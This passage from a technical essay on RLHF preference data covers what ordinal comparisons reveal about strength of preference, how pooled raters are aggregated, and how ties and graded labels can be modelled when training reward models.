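Both developers prefer the better story and the better tax answer, and they could agree on every other comparison too. Their datasets would then be identical, so any algorithm must give them both the same model, which would be wrong for one of them even if they collected more comparisons of the same kind.

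The algorithm's task would only become harder if it also had to serve developers who violate the axioms, so the axioms are not what makes the problem hard. For example, a developer who would refuse even a tiny probability of dangerous advice in exchange for better spelling violates continuity.

The theorem depends on the limit on feasible models. If training could produce any model, the developer would want the best response to every prompt, and enough ordinal data would identify it. Actual training does seem to involve trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. The theorem shows only that every algorithm fails in some possible case, not how often such trade-offs lead to failure.

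### A constant for each prompt and a scale for each prompt

A second result in the same paper identifies which changes to the rewards are harmless. Two reward functions represent the same preferences over models exactly when

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\, r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x)$$

where $a$ is one positive number for all prompts and $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

The constant $b(x)$ is harmless because every model has to answer the same prompts. But multiplying the rewards on one prompt can change which model training favours. If we multiply the storytelling developer's rewards on the tax question by 20, the better tax answer is worth 20 and the better story is still worth 10. Training would now favour model 2, although the developer's preference on each prompt hasn't changed.

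Uneven noise has this effect. A Bradley-Terry model that assumes a noise scale of 1 everywhere recovers the true reward gap divided by the true noise scale, so it shrinks the gaps on noisy prompts. Suppose a change to the language model gains 1 point on a prompt with a noise scale of 1 and loses 2 points on a prompt with a noise scale of 4. The fitted scores show a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5. Training on these scores therefore favors the change, even though it lowers the total true reward by 1 point.

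### What more choices can recover

The theorem assumes that raters compare responses without error, but real raters make errors. These errors make choice data more informative than the theorem allows, because a rater who chooses inconsistently between two responses reveals that they are close in value to that rater. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that if one person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, enough repeated choices would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. Whitfill and Slocum reply that a typical dataset has only one judgment of each pair, so nobody can observe how often a rater would choose differently.

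A reward model can learn more from similar pairs than that reply implies. A network trained on thousands of different misspelled responses, each judged once, can learn that raters reject misspellings about 99% of the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove a general version of this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. If the true reward is a smooth enough function of a text's embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent it), the estimated reward gaps converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. *ResponseRank* (2025) supports the idea with a measure based only on the size of the gap between two responses, regardless of whether their order is right. By this measure, a Bradley-Terry model can learn a significant amount about the size of gaps from ordinal data alone.

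But the convergence proof assumes that raters' errors follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and response, which rules out the difference in noise between the spelling pair and the medical pair. Convergence is also poor when raters are nearly unanimous. An error of half a percentage point changes the reward gap by 0.02 if it turns 50% into 50.5%, but by 0.70 if it turns 99% into 99.5%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

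Sharing weights across pairs also has a drawback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, describes a proof that a reward model with a limited set of features can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The features that would separate the two responses also affect many other comparisons, so the best overall fit can rank this pair incorrectly.

Choices can distinguish the spelling error from the dangerous advice if raters also compare each response with very different ones. Suppose 73% of raters pick a correctly spelled answer over an unrelated answer, C, and 72.5% pick the misspelled version over C. Measured through C, the misspelling lowers the score by 0.03 points, compared with 4.6 in the direct comparison. Suppose also that accurate medical advice beats an unrelated answer 73% of the time and the dangerous version beats it only 5% of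 the time. The gap between those two versions is then 3.9 points. Such indirect comparisons reveal a great deal about strength if they are about equally noisy on both prompts. The usual dataset contains none of them because it has only one pair of responses per prompt, so the network can only infer them from other prompts.

### When order is enough

Another objection is that reward gaps do not need to be right. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", which means that for any two responses, even to different prompts, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. The Bradley-Terry model is then one way to get the order right, and another is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison.

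Order consistency is enough for best-of-n selection, but not for deciding trade-offs between prompts. Suppose two responses to a tax question have true rewards of 10 and 9, and two responses to a medical question have true rewards of 8 and 0. One model gives the responses worth 10 and 0, for a total of 10. Another gives those worth 9 and 8, for a total of 17. If the highest reward were 100 instead of 10, all four responses would stay in the same order, but the first model would have the higher total, 100 to 17.

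*GOPO* (2026) instead changes the training algorithm so that it doesn't rely on reward gaps. It trains the language model on the ranks of the rewards, so a badly estimated gap can no longer dominate an update. This is sensible if the gaps are unreliable, but ranks don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. The algorithm still has to assign a number to each rank, and if it uses the same numbers for every prompt, moving from the worst response to the best counts equally whether the prompt concerns spelling or medicine.

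### Pooling raters who disagree

Most datasets pool comparisons from many raters, so the share of choices favoring one option mixes the number of people on each side with the strength of their preferences.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 3 points and 40% prefer B to A by 10 points. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1. A rater in the larger group picks A with probability $\sigma(3)$, or 95%, and a rater in the smaller group almost never does. The pooled share for A is

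$$0.6 \times \sigma(3) + 0.4 \times \sigma(-10) = 0.57$$

The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.57/0.43), or about +0.29, so training favours A. But the average gap across raters is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.2$, which favours B.

The logistic curve causes the discrepancy because it flattens out. If the smaller group preferred B by only 3 points, the pooled share for A would be 59%, and the average gap would be +0.6. Raising that group's preference from 3 points to 10 reverses the average but lowers the share by only 2 percentage points. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which turns the 57% into a win for A and removes even this small difference.

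*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement among raters as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which makes its answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money.

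They show that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who pick it over another response. Assume that all pairs are compared equally often and that each response can receive any score. At the best fit, the predicted wins of each response match its actual wins, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

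The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda count always gets the higher reward. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this equation already appears in Zermelo's work.

The Borda count is also an average of percentiles. The score of a response $y$ is the percentage of responses that a rater values less than $y$, averaged over raters. A rater's least preferred response gets the same percentile whether the rater considers it catastrophic or only slightly worse than the others. The score also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled, because these determine the percentiles. The rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate.

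Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because the grant divides users far more than other topics do. No algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda order can be wrong even if a majority picks the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

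They tested the idea on Anthropic's preference data, where the hidden context is the instruction to the rater. Raters were told to pick the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

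A reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response partly solved the problem. The range is wide where the two criteria conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range is useful for detecting that raters or criteria disagree, but it does not show whose preference is stronger in units that could be averaged.

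### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues use a ratio called distortion to measure how much average utility a method can lose when it lacks information about strength of preference. They divide the highest average utility that a developer could achieve with full knowledge of everyone's utilities by the average utility that the method achieves from comparisons alone. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 2 can achieve as little as half of the highest possible average utility.

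They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry model. Let $k$ be the largest possible reward gap in units of noise. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

For standard RLHF with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

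| Largest gap, in units of noise | Share picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Choice frequencies reveal less about strength of preference as choices become more reliable. When raters are noisy, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so a stronger preference produces a proportionally larger share of choices. When raters rarely err, mild and strong preferences both produce shares close to 100%.

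The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. In an example with $k = 5$, 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80.1% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, so the special response wins half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons among the other responses are also even, because each person values those responses equally. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the data don't show which response is special, so no method can identify it better than by chance.

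The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $k$ under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Two responses may get their scores mainly from comparisons with a third that the trained model will almost never write, and those scores can be a very poor guide to which of the two is better. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It uses no reward scores and trains the language model so that no other permitted model would win more than half of the comparisons against it. It also handles majority cycles, and its distortion equals the lowest that any method can guarantee.

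These figures are worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested the methods on real ratings. They also extended Nash learning to a system that has some information about its users and can treat overlapping groups differently. The new method matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once, and when the members of a group share a favourite response, the distortion for that group approaches 1. The worst-case factor remains if group membership is unrelated to what people want.

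Their main test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers turned each training respondent's ratings into a single simulated choice, and used other respondents' ratings to measure how well each group did. The choices followed the ratings without noise, so the theoretical guarantees didn't apply. Distortion in the worst-off group still averaged only 1.08 with the new method, and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving coffee at random gave 1.12. Real losses can therefore be much smaller than the theoretical limits, at least for four coffees. But a method that serves the population as a whole can leave some groups worse off than chance would. The researchers picked the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so other groups might benefit less.

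### Comparing strengths between people

All these averages assume that a point of utility means the same for everyone. Economists in the ordinalist tradition doubt this, because they hold that choices reveal the order of a person's preferences but provide no common unit for comparing preferences between people.

In the example of the 60% and the 40%, the smaller group preferred B by 10 points with a noise scale of 1. Suppose these raters instead prefer B by 2 points with a noise scale of 0.2. Their choice probabilities stay the same, but the average gap is now $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = +1.0$, so A is the better response on average. Whether A or B has the higher average therefore depends on the noise scale, which we can't determine from any number of choices. Repeated choices by the same person would not help, although they can reveal the relative sizes of that person's own gaps if the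 noise is constant.

The doubt is a good reason not to read a pooled reward gap as a measure of social benefit. Pooling is still not neutral, because any single reward model has to weigh people against one another. Assuming the same noise scale for everyone treats people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences. Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1, which caps the weight of any one person. Brodkey and colleagues treat rescaled coffee ratings as utilities, so one person's 5 counts as much as another's.

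Whitfill and Slocum's theorem considers the preferences of a single developer, so it avoids comparing strength of preference between people. They do have to make that comparison when they collect data on strength, which they measure by the prices that five labelers would pay for better responses. They divide each labeler's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, and justify this with their result that multiplying the rewards by a constant is harmless, but that result requires the same constant for all prompts. In their training data, each labeler judged different examples, so dividing by five different numbers changes the weight of some prompts relative to others. The adjustment is right if the labelers care equally about the quality of responses and differ only in how they use money, but it removes a real difference if some of them care more.

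Weighting judgments by strength also carries risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Raters also have a reason to exaggerate if stronger reports give them more influence. Under Borda count, raters still have an incentive to misreport, but each rater can gain only a limited amount because they can't rank a response lower than last.

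Some ways of combining utilities need no common unit. The survey on social choice compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the first response by 4 to 3. Doubling the utilities of one half doubles both products, so the ranking stays the same. However, the method needs a meaningful zero for each person, which reward scores lack. It also needs more than one comparison per rater, because an even split can come from an indifferent population or a bitterly divided one. The survey reports that two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish them, under assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of a response.

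## Ties, indifference and "cannot say"

What developers lose by dropping a tie depends on why the rater reported it, and there are at least four possible reasons.

| Why the rater reports a tie | Example | Reward gap that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Two one-line answers both name the capital of Peru correctly | Zero |
| The difference is too small to notice | One of two long essays is very slightly clearer | Small, but not zero |
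| The rater cannot rank them | One reply to a patient is complete but blunt, the other kind but vague | Perhaps none |
| The rater has no opinion | Two programs are in a language that the rater can't read | Unknown |

A single tie button records all four the same way. Dropping the pair makes sense if the rater has no opinion, like a survey respondent who has never thought about the question, but in the first two cases it discards evidence that the gap is small.

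### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) objected that this requires people to detect every difference in utility, however small.

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagined 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

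Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that a person's preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder exactly when each option has a number $u$ such that, for a fixed positive threshold $\delta$,

$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(A) > u(B) + \delta$$

A tie then means only that two options are within $\delta$ of each other. If a reward model treated every tie as a gap of zero, all 401 cups would get the same score, which contradicts the drinker's preference for the first cup over the last. A gap of 0.01 between neighbouring cups avoids this conflict. The gaps add up to 4 over the whole series, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the drinker will pick the first cup over the last 98% of the time, and over the second barely more than half the time.

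### Options that nobody can rank

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could either practise law or play the clarinet for a living, and who finds neither life better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem better. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

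One small improvement isn't enough to show that a rater cannot rank two responses, because a rater who can rank them but misses small differences may give the same answers. Suppose a rater notices only differences of more than 1 point, and three responses are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The rater prefers the third to the first but ties the second with both, even though all three are on one scale.

A better test uses two noticeable improvements in a row. Suppose the person prefers a better-paid legal career to the original, and a third, still better-paid one to the second. The first and third are then more than two thresholds apart, so no option can be within one threshold of both. If the person still can't choose between the clarinet and either of these two careers, a fixed threshold is not the explanation.

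Philosophers disagree about how two careers compare when a person can't rank them. Some hold that one career is better, or that they are equal, and we don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Ruth Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Developers don't need to settle this, because on any of these views a person can be unable to rank two options, and still be unable to after one of them improves.

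*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) argues that choices can provide some evidence of whether someone is indifferent or undecided. Someone who is indifferent between A and B should treat them alike in comparisons with anything else, whereas someone who is undecided may prefer a third option to A but not to B. Random choices between A and B are not enough to distinguish the two, since *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) treats both as possible causes.

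Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, looked for both in an experiment with 273 people. They chose between pairs of £10 gift cards from 50 menus and could select more than one option from each. Some could also postpone a choice at a small cost. Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three rules:

- Choose every option that is at least as good as all the others, with preferences that rank every pair.
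- Choose every option that no other option beats, with preferences that leave some pairs unranked.
- Choose an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise postpone, again with some pairs unranked.

One of these rules came within 10% of a perfect fit for 56% of the participants. The first rule fitted best for 34%, and the other two together for 22%. Nearly 80% of the participants whom the rules fitted were indifferent between at least two options. Among those with unranked pairs, nearly two thirds showed indecision that Gerasimou could distinguish from indifference.

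Genuine indifference therefore seems common, at least for gift cards, and some people are also undecided. But the second rule would also fit people with a simple threshold, because a semiorder leaves close options unranked. Some of the apparent indecision could come from differences too small to notice.

### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in two main ways, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge perceives the reward gap with some noise and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$ and the strengths $p$ from the original model, the probabilities are

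$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + \theta p_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,p_A p_B}{(p_A + \theta p_B)(p_B + \theta p_A)}$$

The first formula equals $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$, which is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by the threshold. As the noise approaches zero, it becomes the semiorder rule.

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom instead. The odds of A winning rather than B must stay at $p_A/p_B$ when ties are possible, a condition that the Rao-Kupper model violates. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

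$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + 2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_A + p_B + 2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}$$

In this model, a tie behaves like a third option whose reward is the average of the other two rewards plus a constant. The model has no threshold or other mechanism to explain why a judge would declare a tie.

The Rao-Kupper model with $\theta = 2$ and Davidson's model with $\nu = 1/2$ both predict that equally strong responses tie one third of the time. If A is four times as strong as B, a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39, then in the Rao-Kupper model A wins with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, B wins with probability 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9, and they tie with probability 2/9. In Davidson's model, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, so A wins with probability 4/7, B wins with probability 1/7, and they tie with probability 2/7.

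| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap fitted after dropping ties | Gap fitted after splitting ties equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% | 1.39 | 0.92 |

The last two columns show the results of then fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Dropping ties recovers the true gap if Davidson's model is right, but exaggerates it if raters have a threshold. With a threshold, small gaps grow by about a third and large ones by at most 0.69 points, so their relative sizes also change. Counting each tie as half a win for each side shrinks the gap under either model.

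Both formulas make ties most likely when the reward gap is zero. This suits responses that are equal or nearly equal, but not the other two kinds of tie. A rater who can't read a programming language may report a tie for every pair of programs, good or bad, and fitting either model to those ties would give all the programs about the same reward.

### A third answer or a forced choice

Fechner and most other early psychophysicists let observers say they were undecided. According to *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017), this third answer fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived, which treats judging as comparing noisy evidence with a cut-off. Most experimenters now tell undecided observers to guess.

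The argument for forcing a choice is that people can perceive differences they deny noticing. Peirce and Jastrow challenged the idea of a least perceptible difference in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). Their observers had to say which of two pressures was greater even when they felt no difference, and they were right more often than chance would predict.

If the Rao-Kupper model holds, asking raters who report a tie to also guess which response is better adds little information. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a quantity. When two responses are equally strong and a third of judgments are ties, it is 0.250 per forced choice and 0.296 per judgment with a tie option. For estimating the reward gap, 100 judgments with a tie option give as much information as about 119 forced choices. Adding the guesses would raise the information per judgment only to 0.306.

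Guesses can also follow habit. Suppose an observer compares two identical tones, is undecided 40% of the time, and guesses "first" in 80% of those cases. The observer will choose the first tone 62% of the time, as if it sounded louder. If "undecided" were allowed as a third answer, the result would be 30% "first", 30% "second" and 40% "undecided", which correctly shows no difference in perception. In simulations by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, allowing a third answer gave more accurate estimates than forcing a choice.

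They also point out an inconsistency in the standard theory. Its model of forced choices implies that observers always perceive some difference, but its model of same-or-different judgments includes a range in which they perceive none.

There is also evidence against their own model. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared it with a signal detection model on 19 sets of forced choices that showed a bias in decisions. The signal detection model did better in 18 of them, after a penalty for the indecision model's extra parameters. This is a good reason to doubt that observers guess whenever the evidence falls within a certain range. It is weaker evidence about the response format, because these observers could not give a third answer.

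Food researchers test the format more directly by giving people two identical samples, known as a placebo pair. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers reported a preference between identical products. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues call it well established that a sizable proportion do so even when they can answer "no preference". In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe using placebo pairs to identify and exclude consumers who avoid that answer. The standard for these tests from ASTM, a standards body, permits tests with or without a "no preference" option but requires a different analysis for each.

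A third answer therefore has its own bias, since people may avoid it to seem discerning or choose it to save effort. NVIDIA left "equally good" out of HelpSteer2 because raters might use it to save effort. Placebo pairs could measure how much raters avoid a third answer, but the pairs would have to be close paraphrases because raters would recognise two copies of the same text.

Forcing a choice can also distort a majority vote. In Gerasimou's example, Anna prefers a tree-planting scheme to a playground, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If Basel and Cora have to choose and both happen to pick the playground, it wins two votes to one, although nobody prefers it. The same can happen when three raters vote on a pair of responses. In the gift card experiment, people who could postpone a choice were also significantly more consistent than those who had to choose.

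Language models have a similar guessing habit. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that when models had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to pick the one labelled A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labelled B. Averaging over both orders of the options turned these choices into 50-50 splits and made a fitted utility model better at predicting other choices. The researchers interpret the habit as an expression of indifference. But averaging would also help if the models favoured a letter whenever their preferences were weak, and a 50-50 split could equally come from options that a model cannot rank.

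### Training on tied pairs

Developers also commonly exclude close pairs from DPO. Meta, for example, discarded pairs with similar responses when it trained Llama 3. Chen and colleagues tested whether such pairs are useful by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models. Training then still raises the reward gap for pairs with a winner, but moves it towards zero for tied pairs.

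In one test, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation labelled as the winner, reduced translation quality. The modified versions of DPO avoided this loss and kept the trained model closer to its starting point.

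Leaving out ties also made the model worse at recognising them. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs usually gave one translation in a tied pair a probability of winning close to 100%. When the Rao-Kupper formula was used to classify new pairs, this model correctly identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. The version trained with that formula identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the tied ones.

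*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used a similar threshold model and reported better results than DPO, even on data without ties. It counted two responses as tied when GPT-4 had given them the same overall quality score. One such pair is two nearly identical descriptions of the dancer Ninette de Valois, both scored 8.5, yet the usual binary version of the dataset labels one as preferred.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from pairs of nearly equal measured quality. Neither team used ties that people had reported, so their results may not extend to raters who were undecided or had no opinion. Each of Guo and colleagues' scores is a weighted average of qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so a more helpful response can tie with a more truthful one. The scores may therefore hide the fact that some pairs would be hard to rank.

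### What a tie says about two models

Ties on Arena do come from people. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of the site's comparisons ("battles"): 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between search models and 30,000 between models that can read images. Ties made up about 30% to 40% of each set.

The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after ties, predictions improved under all four rating systems tested, by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, even though the predictions still covered ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

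These gains are relative, and the absolute gains are smaller. For Bradley-Terry ratings of the image models, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, from 46.96% to 47.46%. The chess rating system Elo gained the most, and TrueSkill, which treats a tie as a difference in performance within a margin, gained the least. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing a poor treatment of ties, though Glicko-2, which has no such margin in its updates, gained only slightly more than TrueSkill.

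Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other battles end in a tie, about 48% of those with the easiest questions would. Above 0, difficulty made no significant difference to how often battles tied. The most subjective questions produced fewer ties than average.

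The gap between two models' ratings barely predicted ties, which Tang and colleagues take as further evidence that ties largely do not indicate equal ability. But the older tie formulas also predict a weak relationship unless the gaps are large. If equal models tie a third of the time, a model twice as strong as its opponent should tie 30% of the time under Rao-Kupper and 32% under Davidson, or 0.90 and 0.96 times as often as equal models. Tang and colleagues found ratios of 0.89 to 0.96 for the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps. These ratios fit the formulas if the stronger models in those battles were typically about twice as strong as their opponents. If they were four times as strong, the data would count against both formulas, since Rao-Kupper predicts a ratio of 0.67 and Davidson 0.86.

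The study also concerns ratings of models, while a reward model scores individual responses. If a strong model and a weak one both name the capital of Peru correctly, a tie is an accurate judgment of their answers, though it is little evidence of which model is better. Skipping such ties may improve a leaderboard, but a reward model can learn from them that the two answers deserve nearly the same score.

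## Graded comparisons: "slightly better" and "much better"

A tie button lets raters report that neither response is better. A graded comparison lets them report how much better one response is. Nearly all raters prefer a corrected spelling to a misspelling and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, but they could mark the corrected spelling "slightly better" and the accurate advice "much better". The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does not take these grades as input, so developers who want to use them have to modify the loss.

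### Four losses for graded labels

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a set of 1.4 million comparisons. Raters had to choose a response and then grade their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta put the grade inside the logistic function as a margin $m$. With $\Delta$ for the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, the margin loss is

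$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and a second set one third that size. Lambert explains that developers can also take the margin from separate ratings, so that a response rated 5 against one rated 2 gives a margin of 3. When the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 3 raises the loss to 2.13, the same as the ordinary loss when the rejected response scores 2 points higher. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the scores long after the ordinary loss would have levelled off.

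In the HelpSteer2 study, Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm, where it multiplies the whole loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times in the dataset. If all the raters of a pair give the same grade, the weighting does not change each response's share of the votes, so the best-fitting score gap for that pair stays the same. The weights matter when fitting one pair worsens the fit to another because they share network parameters, or when the two sides of a pair give different grades. If 73 raters find A slightly better and 27 find B much better, A has 73 weighted votes and B has 81, so B gets the higher score.

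A soft label replaces the recorded choice with a probability $p$ that depends on the grade:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this method to Apple and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$. Training on a label of 0.95 therefore moves the gap towards ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and narrows it if it is larger.

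Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people choose a grade, and that developers have to pick the numbers by hand. They use ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap with some logistic noise and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. Training learns the thresholds $\zeta$ between the ranges together with the reward scores. With only one threshold on each side of zero, this is the Rao-Kupper model of ties. If a grade's range runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, its probability is

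$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the gap between responses A and B, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade.

### From a reward gap to seven labels

Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side of zero (values invented for this example) and response A scores 2 points above response B. The label "A better" covers perceived gaps from 1.5 to 3, so its probability is $\sigma(3-2) - \sigma(1.5-2) \approx 0.731 - 0.378$, or about 35%. The same method gives the probabilities of the other labels.

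| Label | Perceived gap | Probability if the true gap is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 3 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
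| B much better | Below −3 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The four losses give very different results for the spelling error and the dangerous advice. Suppose that 99 of 100 raters pick the better response in each pair, and that all 100 grade their preference as "slightly better" for the spelling pair and "much better" for the medical pair. If the gap for each pair can take any value, the best-fitting gaps are as follows.

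| Loss | Spelling pair | Medical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | 1.0 | 7.6 |

Weighting has no effect on the spelling gap, which was already too wide, and the margin widens it. Soft labels and thresholds shrink it. Under the threshold model, a gap of 4.6 would make "much better" the most likely label, which contradicts what the raters said.

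The threshold model still assumes the same noise for every pair. At a gap of 1, it predicts that 18% of raters would prefer the misspelled version, but only 1% do. "Much better" also has no upper limit, so the gap for the medical pair again depends on how close the raters are to unanimous.

### Whether grades improve reward models

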